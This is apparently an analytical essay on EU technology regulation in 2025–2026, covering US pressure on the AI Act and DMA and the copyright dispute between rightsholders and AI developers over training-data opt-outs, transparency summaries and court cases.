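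US criticism of EU technology law had traditionally concerned protectionism and discrimination, but under Trump's second administration it increasingly extended to alleged government censorship and the EU's democratic legitimacy, as Velliet (2026) described in *Trump II and Digital Governance*. Virkkunen said of the digital rules, "We are not regulating the content at all," in an interview with Murray (2025), *EU digital rules are fair, because they apply to everybody*, and added that the laws oblige platforms to assess systemic risks. This goes a little too far, since the DSA also governs how platforms handle illegal content, and a platform worried about a fine may remove too much. But the censorship charge has little to do with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems or model documentation.

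The Commission also answered that the EU has the right to make its own laws. This argument doesn't depend on whether the laws are good, and it explains why EU officials could talk to Washington regularly while denying that they were negotiating over legislation.

### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič returned from Washington and proposed a "digital dialogue". "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk," he said, according to Kroet. Such a dialogue could change how the EU enforces a law without changing its text, which may be why both sides were willing to discuss it.

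Relations worsened in the summer. In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July 25 US lawmakers urged him to open trade investigations into EU technology rules (Foo 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The Commission then fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Trump responded by announcing a Section 301 investigation and said he was considering a tariff (Ingham 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

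No result of that investigation had emerged by early December. In a separate Section 301 decision in November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that burdened American commerce. The EU was one of the 14, according to Stan (2026), in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*. The resulting tariff proposal was not a penalty over digital law.

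In October Politico reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that the US had again refused to lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA (quoted by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat, 2026). The Commission declined to comment. Lutnick had made almost the same demand a year earlier.

The Commission's enforcement powers over new GPAI models began on 2 August as planned. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the EU. The Commission was also renewing its push for global AI rules, hoping that Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make agreement easier. According to Uuk, Virkkunen had said in October that the EU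 would keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

### Did US pressure change the AI Act?

The best evidence that US pressure influenced the EU comes from November 2025, shortly before the omnibus. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times, cited a senior EU official who said Brussels was "engaging" with Washington over changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. It also described European fears that Trump might cut off intelligence or weapons to Ukraine, or start a trade war. The Commission confirmed "constant contacts" with Washington but insisted on its legislative sovereignty, according to TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules*.

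These statements show that the two governments discussed the Act and that the EU had reasons to avoid angering Trump, but not that any provision changed as a result. The Financial Times also named large technology companies and European groups as sources of pressure, and the standards for high-risk systems were late regardless of the US position.

The EU's concessions don't match American demands especially well. The US Mission had concentrated on the code and the rules for GPAI models, but the EU kept the dates for those. It delayed the high-risk rules, and European companies and several governments had also wanted more time for them. The Commission had proposed that delay before Lutnick made his steel offer, so the offer can't explain it. No concession on the AI Act can therefore be tied to US pressure alone, though the pressure probably made a delay easier to support.

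Influence on enforcement would be harder to detect. Officials told Thomas in November 2025 that the Commission would probably keep trying to calm American concerns over the DMA and DSA, despite Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera's calls for a tougher approach (*EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words*). A regulator can do this by opening fewer cases or setting lower fines, without announcing either choice. By December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers over GPAI models under the AI Act for only four months, and the unit responsible for AI safety had about 40 people. A slow start could reflect a shortage of staff as easily as caution towards Washington.

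## How rightsholders and AI developers fought over copyright

None of Datta's confirmed stories covers the copyright dispute, but it is well documented in drafts, public statements and court papers. Rightsholders wanted to know which works AI developers had used, to be able to refuse that use, and to be paid. Developers wanted to keep training on the open web without first asking every owner for permission.

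Rightsholders were hopeful at first. In March 2024 the record industry's federation, IFPI, praised the AI Act for providing "first tools" to enforce their rights, according to Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. Sixteen months later, a broad coalition that included many of the same industries called the Commission's application of the Act a betrayal.

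### The two duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every GPAI provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

Neither duty determines whether training on a copyrighted work is legal. That depends mainly on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information) if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders can opt out, and for material on the public web they can do so with a signal that software can read. A provider's copyright policy must include a way to find and obey these signals.

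Copyright holders say nobody had AI in mind when the directive passed, according to The Irish Times' *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* (2025). Bird & Bird's *MEPs attempt to strike a new balance between AI and copyright* reports that a study for the European Parliament found a mismatch between the directive's mining exception and the way developers train models. The developers' best reply is that Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to respect opt-outs from the exception, which would make little sense if lawmakers thought it didn't cover training.

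### One publisher's opt-out

A newspaper publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training can add an instruction to robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a website crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit. Developers that have signed the code of practice must use crawlers that read and follow this file. Those that haven't signed must still respect opt-outs, but can choose their own method.

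Some articles may reach the developer anyway. The instruction covers only the publisher's website, so a crawler can still copy the articles from another site that allows crawling. The developer might also have copied the articles before the publisher opted out, or obtained them in a dataset that someone else collected.

The developer then trains its model, releases it and publishes the summary. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, large providers list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. If the publisher finds its domain on the list, it knows that the developer collected a comparatively large amount from its site, but not which articles or when. If the domain is missing, the developer may still have collected something. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that a summary can't show which works a developer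 used. The publisher's own server logs may record a crawler's visits, but not what happened to the pages afterwards.

A publisher can complain to the contact point that signatories must provide, but the developer decides what to do. The AI Office can act against a provider that has no proper policy or summary. It can't award damages, and under the Act's recitals it should not check training data work by work.

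Signing the code doesn't protect the developer from a lawsuit either. The copyright chapter's preamble states that following the code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* points out that rightsholders who suspect infringement still have to go to court. The publisher would need to show the court that the developer copied its articles and that a valid opt-out was in place at the time. It might also have to show that EU law applies, because the training may have taken place outside the EU.

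### From the third draft to the final text

In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), who led the working group responsible for the copyright section, presented the March version as simpler and clearer than the first two. That version had six copyright measures, and the final chapter has five.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
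|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawlers must read and follow it | Unchanged |
| Other opt-out signals | "Best efforts" to identify and obey suitable ones | Identify and obey suitable ones |
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" not to crawl them | Do not crawl sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers |
| Datasets collected by others | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector's crawler followed robots.txt | No equivalent measure |
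| Copyright policy | Providers encouraged to publish a summary | Unchanged |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts to stop models memorising works so closely that they repeatedly produce infringing copies | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content |
| Complaints | Contact point and complaints system; provider may refuse unfounded or excessive complaints | Provider must also handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, with exceptions for unfounded or repeated ones |

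Most of the changes favoured rightsholders. The stricter wording on piracy sites mattered because evidence from an American lawsuit had revealed in January 2025 that Meta knowingly trained models on LibGen, a library of pirated books. But the drafters dropped the measure on datasets collected by others, which leaves open one way the newspaper's articles could reach a developer.

The argument over robots.txt was harder to resolve. According to Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, robots.txt was not designed for copyright, and rightsholders say it gives them too few options. A newspaper can at least use it on its own website, but songs are shared across many sites, so a record company would do better with a signal inside the music file. The final chapter covers such signals only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are widely used and resulted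 from broad discussions. Rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement for robots.txt, and one researcher listed six alternatives. Until rightsholders agree on more signals, robots.txt will be the only one that signatories are certain to obey.

Publishers also worry that blocking a company's AI crawler could make their articles harder to find in that company's search engine. Both versions only encourage signatories to prevent this.

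### The rightsholders' objections

On 28 March 2025 a coalition that included federations of film producers, book publishers, record companies and journalists rejected the third draft, writing, "No code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft" (Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, Fortune). The coalition objected that robots.txt was the only opt-out the draft treated as binding, and that developers would no longer have to be open about how they respected opt-outs. In the full statement, STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, it also accused the drafters of contravening EU law and ignoring lawmakers' intent.

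Rightsholders had some reason to prefer no code at all. If the code had failed, the AI Act would have allowed the Commission to write binding common rules for GPAI providers itself. Rightsholders could reasonably hope for more from such rules, though they could also have ended up with less. The Commission replied that the draft was a compromise and that it would look at the final version before deciding whether to approve it.

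COMMUNIA, which campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge and usually disagrees with large rightsholders, shared the complaint about openness. It called the draft a mixed bag but complained in the title of its piece *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that "copyright transparency is unwanted, and it shows".

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Right holders consider themselves sidelined in EU's AI approach* that by mid-April rightsholders felt the drafters had steadily weakened the copyright measures, and they were putting their effort into the training summary instead. This made sense because the summary was compulsory, while developers could decline to sign the code.

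On 30 July, a broad coalition of rightsholders formally rejected the code, the Commission's guidelines and the template in News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The coalition said the template would not give sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training and called this "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives", a passage quoted in Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice obligations seem to favor platform providers*.

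The coalition had a stronger case against the template than against the code. A photographer or novelist can learn almost nothing about their own work from a list of the most heavily scraped domains, whereas several of the code's measures had become stricter since March.

### The developers' objections

*Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that technology companies also disliked the third draft. Piracy Monitor quotes one industry statement objecting that the final version's complaints system, provisions on search engines and "vague processes" for developing new opt-outs created legal uncertainty. CCIA Europe, the lobby group that had called for a pause in the Act, considered the final code a disproportionate burden.

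The objection to vague opt-outs is fair, since engineers can't program a crawler to obey a signal that nobody has defined. The complaints system is harder to object to, because providers must have a copyright policy anyway, and without a contact point a rightsholder's first step might be a lawyer's letter.

CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project returned to opt-outs in September 2026, when Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission could make AI innovation "significantly harder and more expensive" by imposing opt-out mechanisms that do not work. Wham recommended international standards instead. Common standards would suit both sides in the long run, but developers lose less from a delay because they can keep training during the discussions.

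In early 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a clear copyright exemption, arguing that American companies would be at a disadvantage because Chinese competitors did not respect copyright. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database and also builds AI products, opposed the exemption. According to Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, the US Justice Department sided with developers on 1 September 2026, when it asked a Manhattan court to treat the training of large language models as fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without a licence.

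### Bruegel's criticism

The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel also thought the EU was too strict, but it worried more about the supply of training data than about paperwork. Its paper *A planned code of practice* (2025), published two weeks after the third draft, argued that the EU was unnecessarily restricting developers' access to copyrighted material to train models on. The paper accepted some of the draft's measures and agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected works.

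In September, Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) judged that the changes in the final code would keep AI growing for the time being but would create new problems. One concern was the cost of arranging licences. For millions of small websites, finding the owner and agreeing a price could cost more than the text is worth to a developer. The problem is much less serious for a record company or newspaper group that can license its whole catalogue in one contract.

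The argument about access also leaves out part of the rightsholders' case. If a chatbot's answers replace visits to a newspaper's website, the newspaper earns less and may publish less, and developers would eventually have less new material to train on. The size of this effect is uncertain, and it probably differs a lot between news and old novels.

### Parliament, the Commission and the Court in 2026

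On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Voss had led the work on it. Members asked for transparency, fair payment and a way for rightsholders to keep their works out of AI training, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*.

The resolution goes well beyond Article 53. According to SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, Parliament demanded an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training and detailed records of crawling. A developer that failed to provide them could face legal consequences for infringement, and one that lost in court would pay all the legal costs. Parliament also wanted a new licensing market, with voluntary collective agreements for each sector that would include individual creators and small companies.

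SCL doubted, with good reason, that the itemised list was realistic. Copyright arises without registration, so nearly every page in a huge web dataset may contain a protected work, and there is no complete register to check it against. A searchable list of the web addresses a developer had crawled would be far easier to produce and would answer most of the newspaper publisher's questions.

According to Brussels Signal (2026), Voss said that clear rules would also help developers, who would know which content they could use and how to license it. The European Publishers Council's *The EP report on copyright and GenAI sends an important signal* welcomed the vote. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) called the text incoherent and noted that it had no immediate legal effect. Only the Commission can propose a law to put Parliament's demands into practice.

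The Commission has moved slowly in that direction. On 29 September it opened a consultation that covered the use of copyrighted content in AI, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). MLex's *EU moves toward AI-copyright overhaul as creators, tech groups clash* described a step towards "targeted" legislation, in which the Commission asked whether existing rules do enough for licensing, transparency and enforcement. By early December the Commission had not proposed any legislation.

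On the day the consultation closed, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave an opinion in the Court's first case about generative AI. The Hungarian press publisher Like Company had sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. The newspaper publisher would face the same problem of proof.

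Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He wrote in the opinion that training involves copying protected works, so developers need an exception or permission. But he found that applying the mining exception to training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders, which favours the developers' reading of the law.

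Publishers may have a stronger case over how chatbots use articles after training. To answer a question about the news, a chatbot can retrieve current articles from the web and base its reply on them. Szpunar considered this an online use of press publications, which EU law gives publishers a specific right to control. However, whether a particular copy needs permission depends on the circumstances.

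The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December. If the judges follow Szpunar and leave the training questions aside, rightsholders will need another case to get a binding answer on them.
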